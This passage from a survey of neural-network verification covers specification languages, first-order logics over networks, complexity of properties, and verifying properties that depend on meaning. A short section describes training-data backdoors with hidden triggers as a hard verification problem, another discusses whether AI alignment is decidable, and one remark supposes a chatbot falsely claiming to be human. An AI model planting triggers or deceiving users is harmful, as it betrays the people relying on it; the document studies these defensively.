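This is easy to state, but it covers only direct use of the attribute. A network that ignores ethnicity and rejects everyone from certain postcodes satisfies the formula, even if the postcodes reveal ethnicity almost perfectly. None of the benchmark descriptions from 2025 or 2026 contains a fairness property, although the NNV verifier's developers list fairness among the subjects its latest version covers.

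Equivalence compares two networks on the same input:

∀x: ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ

Cordeiro and colleagues also mention a version that compares the networks' predicted classes and ignores the scores. This version is very strict if it must hold for a network and its compressed copy on all inputs, because if the boundary between "cat" and "dog" shifts even slightly, the inputs between the old and new boundaries change class.

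Fixing one of the two runs turns a hyperproperty into an ordinary property, because the specification's writer can run the network once and put its output into the formula as a constant. VNN-LIB 1.0 can describe only one run, but it could express local robustness this way. The Collins benchmark, whose networks predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, likewise has monotonicity properties around given data points. Proving these properties doesn't show that the network is monotonic between two arbitrary points.

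### Global robustness and the decision boundary

Local robustness leaves most of the input space unchecked, and the obvious remedy is to let both inputs vary:

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x) = class(x′)

No useful classifier satisfies this formula. A straight line from any input that the network classifies as a cat to any that it classifies as a dog can be divided into steps no longer than ε. The class must change during at least one step, and the two ends of that step violate the formula because they are at most ε apart but have different classes. This argument works for every network and every ε above zero, so over a range of inputs without gaps, only a classifier that always gives the same answer is globally robust.

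Near (0.3, 0.7), the alarm network computes y = −2x₁. The alarm sounds when y ≤ −0.5, so the decision boundary is at x₁ = 0.25. The alarm sounds at (0.25, 0.7) but not at (0.249, 0.7). Neither decision is a mistake, since a threshold has to be somewhere.

Confidence-based robustness repairs the formula by exempting inputs near the boundary. It requires a stable decision only where the network's confidence exceeds a threshold κ:

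∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and confidence(x) > κ ⇒ class(x) = class(x′)

For the alarm, confidence can be the distance between y and −0.5. In every case of this network, y equals 0, −2x₁ or −x₁ − x₂, so changing both inputs by at most ε changes y by at most 2ε. The formula is therefore true with ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.02, since changing each input by at most 0.01 cannot switch the alarm on or off when y is more than 0.02 from −0.5. The inputs (0.25, 0.7) and (0.249, 0.7) no longer count as a violation because their confidences are 0 and 0.002, both below κ.

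A network that is never confident automatically satisfies the repaired formula. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function and take the highest probability as the confidence. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 leaves every decision the same but makes the probabilities almost equal. A ten-class network is then about 10% confident on every input, and the formula holds for any κ clearly above that. An author therefore also has to check that the network is confident on real data. Softmax also causes a practical difficulty, because linear constraints can't express its exponentials.

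### Testing with NOMOS

Verifiers need to know a network's weights and to support all of its operations, but a tester only has to run it. Christakis and co-authors took the second approach with NOMOS, a language for k-safety properties that they introduced in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022). One of their examples is a bank's credit-screening model. If the model denies a person a loan and the person's income then falls, the model should deny the loan again. With x′ as the same application with a lower income, the property is

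∀x, x′: denied(x) and income(x′) ≤ income(x) ⇒ denied(x′)

The formula relates two decisions without defining who deserves a loan, which even the bank may be unable to write down. Most people would agree that a model that violates the formula is faulty.

The NOMOS framework generates inputs, runs the model on each group of k related inputs and reports the groups that break the property. It found violations in case studies from several domains. Christakis and co-authors say developers can use such violations to train better models, and they see model repair and guided training as promising next steps.

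Testing also lets authors generate the second input with any program, such as one that blurs an image or rewrites a sentence, because nobody has to translate that program into constraints. But a test that finds no violations proves nothing about inputs it didn't try. NOMOS therefore shows that people can write these properties for many kinds of model, but leaves open whether anyone can prove them.

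### Why robustness dominates

Alberti and colleagues attribute the focus on robustness to the kind of data that modern networks process. Specifying the correct output for images or text is often impractical or impossible, but local robustness remains well defined. Writing a local robustness property requires an example, a distance and the class that should stay the same, so a script can generate one from every picture in a labelled dataset. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the proposers drew 100 test images at random for each of two networks, while writing the ten original ACAS Xu properties required people who understood collision avoidance.

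The same researchers also blame the languages. According to Alberti and colleagues, VNN-LIB was originally designed around local robustness, and both they and Cordeiro and colleagues argue that more expressive languages would let people verify a wider range of properties. The benchmarks contain good evidence that the old format got in people's way:

- The power-grid team built the constraints into the network because VNN-LIB has no sine or cosine.
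- The LinearizeNN team, whose property relates a controller's output to its input, added a connection that copies the input to the output.
- A learned database index consists of many networks in a tree, where the first chooses which one to run next. The NN4Sys team replaced the tree with one larger network because verifiers could not handle the choice.
- The team behind *NN4SysBench*, the fuller collection from which that benchmark comes, found that verifiers had limited support for such systems and built a separate compatible version for them.

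The 2026 round is a more direct test because it was the first after the release of VNN-LIB 2.0. Of its five new benchmarks, one contains ordinary robustness properties and the other four exist only in the new format. These four include the two that compare runs or networks, and a cruise controller with non-linear constraints. People evidently wanted to write properties that they could not write conveniently before.

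But this evidence is limited. Two of the four reuse the ACAS Xu networks. Socrates, DNNP and NOMOS all appeared between 2020 and 2022 and allowed richer properties, yet robustness still dominates. The workarounds also show that determined authors could get around the format's limits, though only by verifying a network that differs from the one in use.

The competition's purpose also favours robustness. Teams that build verifiers proposed eight of the 11 robustness benchmarks, usually to test how fast or how general verifiers are, and a large supply of similar problems suits that aim. Participants also vote on the benchmarks, and only benchmarks with votes from at least half of the participants enter the main track. All four benchmarks that require VNN-LIB 2.0 ended up in the secondary track, where only six verifiers appear in the final ranking. The counts therefore reflect what verifier developers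 find useful more than what users of networks need.

Both explanations are partly right, because they apply to different properties. Like robustness, monotonicity, fairness and equivalence don't require anyone to define the correct answer for any single input. Authors can already state these properties in mathematics, so a better language and better verifiers remove the main obstacle. For aircraft and power grids, experts and physical laws supply rules about what the answers should be. Photographs and sentences usually have no such source of rules, and adding operators to a language doesn't provide one.

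### Language models

No benchmark description from 2025 or 2026 includes a property of the text that a language model writes, though one new benchmark, smart_turn_multimodal, has no description yet. The largest network in the competition's published size table, VGGNet-16, has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the language model gpt-oss-120b.

The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to stating a property of a chatbot. The researchers who proposed it mention an EU law that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks. One of the benchmark's two datasets contains different ways of asking this question. A language model converts each sentence into a vector, and a classifier with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters predicts whether the sentence asks the question. For each sentence that does, the researchers generated variants with the same meaning, found the smallest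 box that contains all their vectors, and required the classifier to be correct at every point in the box.

The verified network is thus a filter that could sit in front of a chatbot. The proof covers neither the language model that produces the vectors nor the chatbot's reply. A chatbot could receive every such question correctly labeled and still answer that it is human without violating any of the 1,080 properties.

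## What first-order languages provably cannot say

A property may be missing from the benchmarks because nobody thought to write it or because a file format made it hard to write. For other properties, there is a proof that no formula in a given language expresses them. Such a proof requires an exact definition of the language, and the main results here concern first-order logics. In these logics, "for all" and "there exists" range over individual objects, such as numbers or neurons, but not over sets or functions.

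### A logic that mentions only the function

*Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) borrows the idea of a query language from databases and compares two logics for neural networks. The first is FO(R, F), where FO stands for first-order, R for the real numbers and F for the function the network computes. Its formulas can use addition, multiplication, comparisons, "and", "or", "not" and both quantifiers in any order. They can apply F to any numbers but can't refer to anything else about the network. A linear version of the logic also forbids products of two variables.

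Robustness, monotonicity and individual fairness all have formulas in this logic, and so do properties that current verifiers can't handle. Suppose a bank grants credit when F(x) ≥ 0.9 and has rejected application a. The applicant would like to know the smallest change that leads to approval. The formula

F(x) ≥ 0.9 and ∀y: F(y) ≥ 0.9 ⇒ d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a)

picks out the successful applications x that are closest to a, where d is a distance such as the largest difference in any entry.

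A formula whose variables are all quantified is a sentence, which is either true or false of a given network. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can decide every sentence of FO(R, F). It replaces F with the constraints that describe the network, which leaves a statement only about real numbers. Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides all such statements. The known procedures are very complex, so Grohe and colleagues use the logic mainly as a standard of comparison for other languages.

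### Two networks, one function

Consider two networks with one input:

Network A: y = x
Network B: y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For the input 3, network B computes 3 − 0 = 3, and for −3 it computes 0 − 3 = −3. Like network A, it always returns its input, but it has two hidden neurons and A has none.

Every sentence of FO(R, F) has the same truth value on A and B. The proof works upwards from the smallest parts of a sentence:

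- F gives the same result for the same number in both networks, so every arithmetic expression has the same value.
- A comparison of two such expressions is therefore true in both networks or false in both.
- The truth of a combination with "and", "or" or "not" depends only on the truth of its parts.
- The sentence "for all x, C" is true if C holds for every real number x. Both networks agree on C for each number, so they agree on the whole sentence. The same goes for "there exists".

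The proof assumes only that A and B compute the same function, so it applies to every such pair. FO(R, F) is therefore model-agnostic, and it cannot define any property that holds for one network but not for another that computes the same function.

One such property is "the network has a hidden neuron", which is true of B but not of A. Another is "the network contains a neuron that engineers could delete without changing any output". B lacks this property, because deleting either of its neurons would change the output for some inputs. Adding the term 0 × ReLU(x − 1) to B keeps the function the same but adds a neuron that engineers could delete.

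The proof also applies to more powerful logics, such as those with integrals, probabilities or quantifiers over sets, as long as their formulas refer to the network only through F. Someone who regards a model's beliefs as internal states therefore needs a language that refers to those states. For guarantees about behaviour, the restriction is convenient, because everything engineers have proved about the network's outputs remains true if they delete the idle neuron.

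### Integrals

A property that depends only on the function can still be undefinable, even though the same-function argument doesn't apply to it. Grohe and colleagues prove this for the property that the integral of F from 0 to 1 is zero, meaning that the areas above and below the axis are equal.

The proof relies on the fact that first-order logic can't compare the sizes of sets in general. For any particular number, a formula can state that two finite sets both have that many elements. If the number is two, for example, it states that each set contains two different points and no third. But logicians have long known that no single formula can express "these sets have equally many elements" for finite sets of every size, even if it may use the order of the elements. A collapse theorem shows that allowing formulas to add and multiply real numbers doesn't help either.

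Grohe and colleagues turn a pair of sets, S₁ and S₂, into a function. The function has a triangular tooth above the axis at each point of S₁ and one below the axis at each point of S₂, and is zero elsewhere. Suppose S₁ = {0.2, 0.6}, S₂ = {0.4, 0.8}, and each tooth is 0.1 wide and 1 high. Each tooth then has area 0.05, so the integral is 2 × 0.05 − 2 × 0.05 = 0. Without the point 0.8, the integral would be 0.05. In general, the integral is zero exactly when the two sets have the same size.

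Suppose a sentence of FO(R, F) could express "the integral is zero". A first-order formula can describe the saw-tooth function, so substituting that formula for F would give a formula for "equally many elements". No such formula exists, so neither does the sentence about the integral. The theorem holds even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, because they can compute all these saw-tooth functions.

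The theorem shows that no single sentence works for networks of every size. If F has at most ten straight pieces between 0 and 1, we can use a sentence stating that there are eleven points from 0 to 1 such that F is straight between neighbouring points and the areas of the pieces add up to zero. Functions with more pieces need longer sentences. The theorem limits only what the language can express, since it is easy to write a program that computes the integral for any given ReLU network with one input.

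### Averages and probabilities

If the input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average output equals the integral, so "the average output is zero" is also undefinable.

Probabilities need a slightly different construction, because the theorem itself is only about integrals. Take the claim that the output is positive for at least 99% of inputs between 0 and 1. Start with a function that is positive below 0.99 and negative above. For each element of S₁, add a tooth above 0.99 that makes the function positive on a short interval of width w. For each element of S₂, add a tooth below 0.99 that makes it negative on an interval of the same width. The share of inputs with a positive output is now

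0.99 + w × (size of S₁ − size of S₂)

This is at least 99% exactly when S₁ has at least as many elements as S₂. If a sentence could express the 99% claim, we could therefore use it in both directions to express that the two sets are the same size. So the 99% claim is undefinable as well.

Some statements about averages and probabilities remain definable:

- A ReLU network's output has no jumps, so if it is positive at one point, it is positive on a whole interval around that point. "The output is positive with probability zero" therefore means the same as "the output is never positive", which needs only a "for all".
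- The average over a fixed list of 100 inputs is a sum of 100 terms divided by 100. A formula can write this out, so it can express an average score on a particular test set.
- A language model's outputs can include the probability of each possible next word. "This word never has a probability above 1%" limits an output and doesn't count inputs. The calculation of these probabilities involves exponentials, however, which Tarski's procedure doesn't cover.

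Statistical certification avoids the problem by estimating such shares from samples, outside the logic.

### A logic of neurons and weights

Grohe and colleagues' second logic, FO(SUM), describes the network as a graph. Its variables stand for neurons, and its formulas can refer to connections, the weight w(u, v) of the connection from u to v, and the constant b(u) that neuron u adds. They can also use arithmetic and sum a quantity over all neurons that meet a condition, much as SQL, the standard database language, can sum the entries of a column.

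A formula in FO(SUM) has to compute the network's output itself. For one input, one hidden layer and one output, the expression is

b(out) + Σᵤ w(u, out) × ReLU(w(in, u) × val + b(u))

where val is the input value and u ranges over the hidden neurons. For network B and the input 3, this gives 1 × ReLU(3) + (−1) × ReLU(−3) = 3. Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, explains that first-order logic without the sum can't do this, because no expression in it can add up the incoming signals of a neuron in general.

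"There is a neuron between the input and the output" is now an ordinary formula, true of B and false of A. Since a sum of ones is a count, an author can also ask whether the first layer has more than a million neurons. A formula can find neurons that don't matter for a given input by comparing the output with and without each one.

If the number of layers is fixed, FO(SUM) can also express integrals. With one hidden layer, neuron u switches on or off at x = −b(u)/w(in, u), and the function can bend only at these points. The formula calculates the area under the function between each pair of neighbouring points and adds up the areas. When several neurons switch at the same point, as both do at 0 in network B, the formula has to divide by the number of duplicates to avoid counting an area more than once.

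Grohe and colleagues' main theorem is that, for a fixed number of inputs and layers, FO(SUM) can express every sentence of the *linear* black-box logic. This is surprising because the black-box logic quantifies over infinitely many real numbers, while FO(SUM) quantifies over finitely many neurons. The proof divides space into cells along the bends of the network's function and the limits that the sentence mentions. Within each cell, the quantifier-free part of the sentence is true everywhere or false everywhere. There are finitely many cells, and groups of neurons can identify them, so quantifying over real numbers reduces to quantifying over cells, even when the quantifiers alternate.

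For any fixed sentence, the time to check it grows only polynomially with the size of the network. But the number of cells rises steeply with the number of inputs, so the method is impractical for an image classifier with 784 pixels. Grohe and colleagues expect the translated queries to be very complex and leave open how useful they can be in practice. They also leave open whether the theorem extends to formulas with products and to activation functions other than ReLU.

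### What changes when the depth is unknown

The formula that evaluates a network needs one nested sum for each layer, so a formula written for three layers can't evaluate a network with 50. Grohe and colleagues prove that rewriting the formula can't remove this limit. If a sentence of FO(SUM) is model-agnostic for networks of every depth, it is true of all networks or of none. Such a sentence therefore can't define even "F(0) = 0", which is true of some networks and false of others.

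The proof uses networks with two long chains of neurons, where only the left chain affects the output. A small network N₁ sits in the middle of the left chain and another, N₂, in the middle of the right chain. Swapping them changes the function the whole network computes from that of N₁ to that of N₂. But a formula of fixed length can only relate neurons that are a limited number of steps apart, so if the chains are long enough, the formula has the same truth value before and after the swap. Since N₁ and N₂ can compute any two functions, a model-agnostic sentence must have the same truth value for all functions.

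Engineers usually know how many layers their network has, so they could write one formula for each depth. To cover all depths at once, Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*, add recursion and call the result IFP(SUM). Its rule for evaluating a hidden neuron refers to itself:

eval(u) ← ReLU(b(u) + Σᵥ w(v, u) × eval(v))

At first only the input neurons have values. Each round gives a value to every neuron whose predecessors already have one, until the output has one. A single formula can now express "F(0) = 0" for networks of any depth.

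Recursion can make numbers grow very quickly. A rule that squares a number at each step, starting with 2, reaches a number with 309 digits after ten steps. Grohe and colleagues therefore study a restricted version that never multiplies two recursively computed values. Its formulas take only polynomial time to evaluate, but even the unrestricted IFP(SUM) can't express some easy questions, such as whether F(1) is an even whole number. The restricted version can express every model-agnostic property that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide, if the weights stay moderate after merging neurons that are certain to compute the same value.

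Other properties can be expressed but are hard to decide. Grohe and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to determine whether a network with one input and one output ever outputs a nonzero value. The black-box sentence for this property is ∃x: F(x) ≠ 0. Earlier hardness proofs used networks with many inputs, but this one encodes many yes-or-no choices in the binary digits of a single number. For example, 0.625 is 0.101 in binary and stands for "yes, no, yes". The network extracts the digits and checks whether the choices satisfy a logical formula.

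So the restricted version of IFP(SUM) can't express this sentence unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Grohe and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that unrestricted IFP(SUM) also fails to express some linear black-box sentences. A stronger mechanism, which can add new elements to the graph at every step, can express all of these sentences at any depth. Grohe and colleagues call it something of a "nuclear option" because it can carry out any computation.

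### Where VNN-LIB 2.0 fits

A VNN-LIB 2.0 query about inputs and outputs alone corresponds to a sentence of FO(R, F) that begins with "there exist" and has no other quantifiers. Hidden variables let the format express queries that this logic cannot. For example, the first neuron of network B can be replaced to give y = 2 × ReLU(x/2) − ReLU(−x) without changing the function the network computes. For inputs from 0 to 5, that neuron then reaches at most 2.5 instead of 5, so the answer to the query "does this neuron ever exceed 4?" changes from yes to no.

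Such a query can mention only the hidden values that its author has named. It has no variables for neurons and can't sum a quantity over all of them, so it is much less expressive than FO(SUM). The table shows what each language can express for networks of any width. For FO(SUM), the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed.

| Property | FO(R, F) | VNN-LIB 2.0 | FO(SUM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output never exceeds 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
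| The network can reach every output | Yes | No | Yes |
| A particular hidden neuron never exceeds 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The average output for inputs from 0 to 1 is zero | No | No | Yes |
| Some neuron makes no difference for a given input | No | No | Yes |

### Why tools reject alternating quantifiers

Verifiers search for an input that meets a list of constraints, so compilers such as Vehicle's reject properties that nest a universal quantifier inside an existential one, or vice versa. An early version of Vehicle, which Daggitt and colleagues described in 2022, rejected every property that contained both kinds of quantifier.

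Nobody has simply extended the search because mixing "there exists" and "for all" makes the problem harder. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, points out that a quantifier-free formula of about the same size as a ReLU network can describe it. A property of the network then becomes a statement about adding real numbers, with the same quantifiers as before. By a theorem that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985, every switch between "there exists" and "for all" moves the problem one level up the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems that starts with NP and co-NP. Ordinary verification is on the first level, where a proposed counterexample is quick to check. On the second level, checking a single proposal can be as hard as a whole verification problem.

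One useful property lost in this way is the absence of a backdoor. An attacker who controls some of the training data can teach a classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. Such a trigger exists if

∃p ∀x: class(x with p added) = the attacker's class

where p ranges over possible triggers and x over a set of images. Verifying one candidate trigger is an ordinary "for all" problem, but there are far too many candidates. A trigger of ten pixels with 256 brightness levels each has 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, variants. Wurm proves that, for triggers with a finite set of permitted values, the problem is among the hardest on the second level. A compiler therefore can't replace it by a polynomial number of robustness queries unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. Specialised methods do exist. Wurm mentions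 one by Pham and Sun that combines sampling with approximate analysis to certify that no trigger of a given shape works at a given rate.

The other example comes from the bank. A regulator might require that everyone whom the bank rejects could succeed after a manageable change:

∀a: F(a) < 0.9 ⇒ ∃x: d(x, a) ≤ r and F(x) ≥ 0.9

Here r limits the size of the change. A counterexample would be an applicant for whom every change within the limit fails, so the verifier would have to solve a "for all" problem for each applicant it considers. The regulator can avoid this by naming the change in advance, for example by requiring that a certain increase in income always be enough. This removes the inner quantifier, so existing tools can check the new requirement, but it is stricter than the original because it fails if some applicants need a different change.

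Both properties are unsupported, but they have formulas in FO(R, F), and an algorithm can in principle decide them for any ReLU network if the sets of inputs and triggers also have formulas. Wurm's results also show that complexity doesn't explain every gap in the benchmarks, because monotonicity and a form of fairness are co-NP-complete, as is ordinary verification of output ranges.

Questions that quantify over the network's weights are harder still. For example, an engineer might want to know whether the network stays safe if radiation or an attacker slightly alters its stored weights. If a signal passes through two neurons, the output contains a product such as w₂ × w₁ × x. This is linear in x when the weights are known, but it is a product of unknowns when they are not. Wurm's proof puts such questions outside the polynomial hierarchy, as far as anyone knows, even for networks that only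 add and multiply and have no ReLU.

More expressive specification languages can also make verification harder. In 2021 Henzinger and colleagues found that verifying quantised networks was PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, a class that complexity theorists believe to be much harder than NP. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) attributes the increase in difficulty to the richer specification language that Henzinger and colleagues used, not to quantisation.

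### Undefinable is not undecidable

A property is *undecidable* if no program can give the correct yes-or-no answer for every system of a given kind. "The integral is zero" is undefinable in FO(R, F) but easy to decide for ReLU networks with one input. Conversely, "this program eventually stops on this input" is easy to state precisely, but Alan Turing proved that no program can decide it for all programs and inputs.

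Henry Rice extended Turing's result in 1953 by proving that a property of programs is undecidable if it depends only on what a program computes and if some programs have it and others lack it. Suppose that a program that never answers lacks the property. To find out whether a program M stops on an input i, we can write a new program that first runs M on i and then behaves like a program that has the property. The new program has the property exactly when M stops on i, so anyone who could decide the property could also solve Turing's problem. If a program that never answers has the property, the same argument works for the property's negation. Rice's theorem covers only model-agnostic properties, which computability theorists call extensional.

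Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and can run for any length of time. The theorem implies that robustness, among other properties, is undecidable. But their definition of a recurrent network includes instructions that set a counter to zero, increase it, decrease it, jump to other instructions and stop. These instructions are enough to run any program, and the proof uses them to do so. The result therefore depends more on the added instructions than on the neurons. Bollig's lecture notes cover a narrower question, the emptiness problem for recurrent networks, which is also undecidable.

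Rice's theorem has led to a dispute about AI safety. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) assume that developers have a judge function that accepts or rejects each output. By the theorem, no program can decide for every possible AI system whether the judge would accept all of its outputs. But they add that an ordinary feedforward network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, a program can decide the question by trying all 2ᴸ inputs and running the judge on each output. This method is far too slow in practice. An image of 784 pixels with 8 bits each has 6,272 bits, so the program would have to try 2⁶²⁷² inputs, a number with 1,889 digits.

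Loops can bring back undecidability. A language model generates text one token at a time until it produces an end marker, and the network doesn't guarantee that it ever will. Software therefore stops it after a maximum number of steps. An agent program may also call the model repeatedly, so those calls need a limit too. Melo and colleagues propose building such limits into every system so that questions about its behaviour remain decidable.

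Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this works only for one fixed system at a time. He cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a first-order sentence is true in *all* finite structures, even though an algorithm can check any single one. He also proves that no algorithm can predict for every self-modifying system whether its next version will still be safe. Both points are correct, but as Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges, they don't contradict Melo and colleagues' claim about a fixed system. Developers could also verify each new version before it runs, or allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. He thinks such measures sacrifice generality, and verifying today's large models would take too much computation anyway.

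Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to a different use of Rice's theorem, the 2021 argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is intelligent. Fox answers that intelligence probably depends on speed as well as on answers, since few people would call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to reply. Two programs can give the same answers at very different speeds, so a property that involves speed isn't extensional, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. A property that isn't extensional can still be undecidable, and Fox gives the example "this machine has n internal states and stops on every input". But a ban on certain outputs depends only on what a program computes, so Fox's objection doesn't apply to it.

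## Properties that depend on meaning

A proof that a property is undefinable in a logic starts from an exact definition of that property, such as "the integral is zero". Nobody has such a definition for a rule like "the car brakes whenever a stop sign is in view". A richer logic would not help, because someone would still have to define which images show a stop sign.

### No formula for a stop sign

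A formula that defines which images show a stop sign does exist in a narrow sense. The number of possible images is finite (about 10⁶¹⁶ for grey images of 16 × 16 pixels with 256 brightness levels), so an enormously long formula could list every one that shows a stop sign. But someone would first have to decide which images belong on the list, including cases where a branch hides half the sign or the sign is part of an advertisement. A shorter formula would have to describe the position, shape and orientation of all possible stop signs in terms of pixels, as Xie, Kersting and Neider point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Nobody knows how to do this for stop signs, cats or dogs.

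Vehicle's algebra, which undoes the scaling of a distance, cannot supply the formula either. A photograph depends on the sign but also on the light, the lens, the weather and everything else in view, and no known equation links the pixels to "stop sign". *Generate and Verify* (2020) describes a method in which a function called the decoder turns a description of a scene into an image, which the perception network then processes. The specification can refer to the scene because the scene is now the input. The proof covers only images that the decoder can produce, so someone still has to show that real photographs resemble them.

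Sentences pose a further problem. An encoder, usually a trained network, turns each sentence into a vector, but most vectors don't encode any sentence, so they can't be translated back. Even a perfect inverse of the encoder would return only words, and nobody has a formula for whether two strings of words mean the same thing. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) add in *NLP Verification* that the answer can depend on the context and on who is judging.

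### Realistic inputs

Specifications that mention no such concept face similar difficulties, because a network only has to behave well on inputs it could actually receive. Researchers call the set of these inputs the data manifold. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, it usually has no precise mathematical definition, so most specifications replace it with small regions around the examples in a dataset.

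Such regions include inputs that don't belong and leave out others that do. The box around a photograph includes patterns of pixel noise that no camera would produce and, if ε is large, images in which nobody could recognise the original object. It usually leaves out a photograph of the same object taken from one step to the left, because moving the camera changes almost every pixel.

Casadio and colleagues measured the problem for sentences, using the two datasets behind the safeNLP benchmark, one with questions about whether the speaker is a robot and one with medical queries. They drew a box around the vector of each of 3,400 robot questions and counted how many of 144,500 slightly altered questions fell inside any box. With ε = 0.005, the verifier ERAN proved that the classifier was correct throughout 89% of the boxes, but the boxes contained only 2% of the altered questions. A high percentage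 of verified boxes therefore doesn't show that the proofs cover many new sentences. With ε = 0.05, the boxes contained 38% of the altered questions, but ERAN could verify almost none of the boxes. The vectors have 30 dimensions, so a box ten times as wide has 10³⁰ times the volume.

### Regions built from paraphrases

A box can follow a sentence's meaning more closely if it is shaped by variants of the sentence that say the same thing. Being inside the box then stands in for the predicate "means the same as this sentence". The safeNLP benchmark uses such boxes. Casadio and colleagues generate the variants by adding typing errors, changing or moving words, or asking a language model to rephrase the sentence. Before drawing the box, they rotate the coordinate axes to match the directions in which the variants' vectors differ most. They also train the classifier on the worst points a search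 can find in the boxes.

The rotation matters because the sides of a box are parallel to the axes. The smallest box containing three variants at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) is a 2 × 2 square, which also contains the distant point (1, 3). If one axis runs along the diagonal, the box shrinks to the line segment through the variants.

Boxes built from word changes had about the same volume as those with ε = 0.05 but contained 48% of the altered robot questions instead of 38%. The verifier Marabou, which is more precise than ERAN, verified 12% of the word-change boxes instead of 2%, and training on the boxes raised this to 45%. For the medical queries, a language model supplied the variants. Marabou verified 82% of those boxes after training, but they contained 28.7% of the altered queries, hardly more than the 28.5% in the simple boxes.

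A later experiment counted only the boxes that Marabou had proved, and the best classifiers covered 22% of the altered robot questions and 71% of the altered medical queries. Casadio and colleagues generated these test sentences from the dataset in much the same way as the variants that define the boxes, so the figures are weak evidence about questions that users phrase in a new way.

They also checked whether the boxes contained sentences with a different meaning, using 40,270 variants of sentences that are not robot questions. At most 3 of the 3,400 boxes contained one, such as "You a chump", and none of the medical boxes contained a sentence from outside their class. But they assumed that the variants used to build the boxes had kept their meaning, and many had not. For example, the language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure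 in having a conversation with someone?" Two annotators read 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings from the robot dataset and judged that 18% and 16% of them, respectively, meant something completely different. Building a box from such a rephrasing puts a sentence with the wrong meaning inside the box, and the test doesn't count this as an error. A verifier can therefore prove that a classifier answers "robot question" throughout a box that contains other questions.

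Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad variants by discarding those whose vectors pointed in a very different direction from the original's. This filter depends on how the encoder represents meaning, which varies between encoders. It kept 67% of Vicuna's rephrasings of the robot questions with one encoder and 82% with another.

### Detectors inside the formula

A specification can also include a trained detector. Cheng, Huang and colleagues did this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) for an Audi network that uses camera images to compute where a car should go next. They attached a learned "input property characterizer" to the network's late layers. This detector receives only the values in those layers, so it cannot detect anything that earlier layers have discarded.

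Xie and colleagues make the detector a separate network. In their language NeSAL, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language, every property has the form

{precondition on x₁, …, xₙ}
y₁ ← h₁(x₁) and … and yₙ ← hₙ(xₙ)
{postcondition on x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ}

Each h is either the network under verification, f, or one of several specification networks, which stand in for concepts. The conditions contain no quantifiers, and the property must hold for all inputs. For the stop sign, f chooses a driving command and the specification network g is a stop-sign detector:

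{x₁ = x₂}
y₁ ← f(x₁) and y₂ ← g(x₂)
{y₂ = yes ⇒ y₁ = decelerate}

The precondition ensures that both networks receive the same image. For a verifier, g only adds constraints of the same kind as those describing f. Cordeiro and colleagues list NeSAL as having no implementation, but Xie and colleagues built a prototype on Marabou with few changes to its core. VNN-LIB 2.0 can also express the stop-sign property because its queries can declare two networks.

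A specification network can also approximate the condition that an input is realistic. An autoencoder, which is a network trained to reproduce its input, tends to reproduce images like those in its training data well and other images badly. A specification can therefore limit a property to inputs that the autoencoder reproduces closely.

Xie and colleagues tested the prototype on 2,200 verification tasks with small images of handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The networks had at most 105 hidden neurons. One property required the classifier to choose a class whenever a separate detector for that class accepted the image. The prototype proved this in all 50 traffic-sign tasks. One digit task ran out of time, and all the others produced counterexamples, unsurprisingly, since nobody had trained the networks to satisfy the properties.

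Xie and colleagues think the proofs succeeded because the traffic sign images were only 16 × 16 pixels. They do not report the detectors' accuracy, which makes the proofs hard to interpret, because every classifier satisfies the property if a detector never accepts an image.

The autoencoder made Marabou's counterexamples more useful. For a property about the confidence of digit classifiers, the counterexamples found without it were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. Xie and colleagues print two counterexamples found with the autoencoder, and these look much more like the training data.

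### Predicates that a language model evaluates

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, rely on a language model to decide whether a predicate is true. Their language ESL, the Expert Specification Language, is for experts in fields such as law who may know little about formal logic. An author gives each predicate a name and an English description, then combines the names into if-then rules. A ban on chewing gum in Singapore's railway regulations becomes, with slightly shortened descriptions:

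InRailway(x): person x is on railway premises
ChewGum(x): person x chews gum or tries to
InRailway(x) ⇒ not ChewGum(x)

The accompanying software, RvLLM, checks one text at a time and proves nothing about texts it hasn't received. In one example, Alex chews gum on a crowded train and the gum lands on a stranger's shirt. A language model lists the people in the story and marks each predicate as true, false or unknown for each person. It marks InRailway as true for both, and ChewGum as true for Alex and unknown for the stranger. An ordinary program then applies the rule, derives that Alex is not chewing gum and reports the contradiction. This program treats ChewGum as a mere name, so only the language model uses the description.

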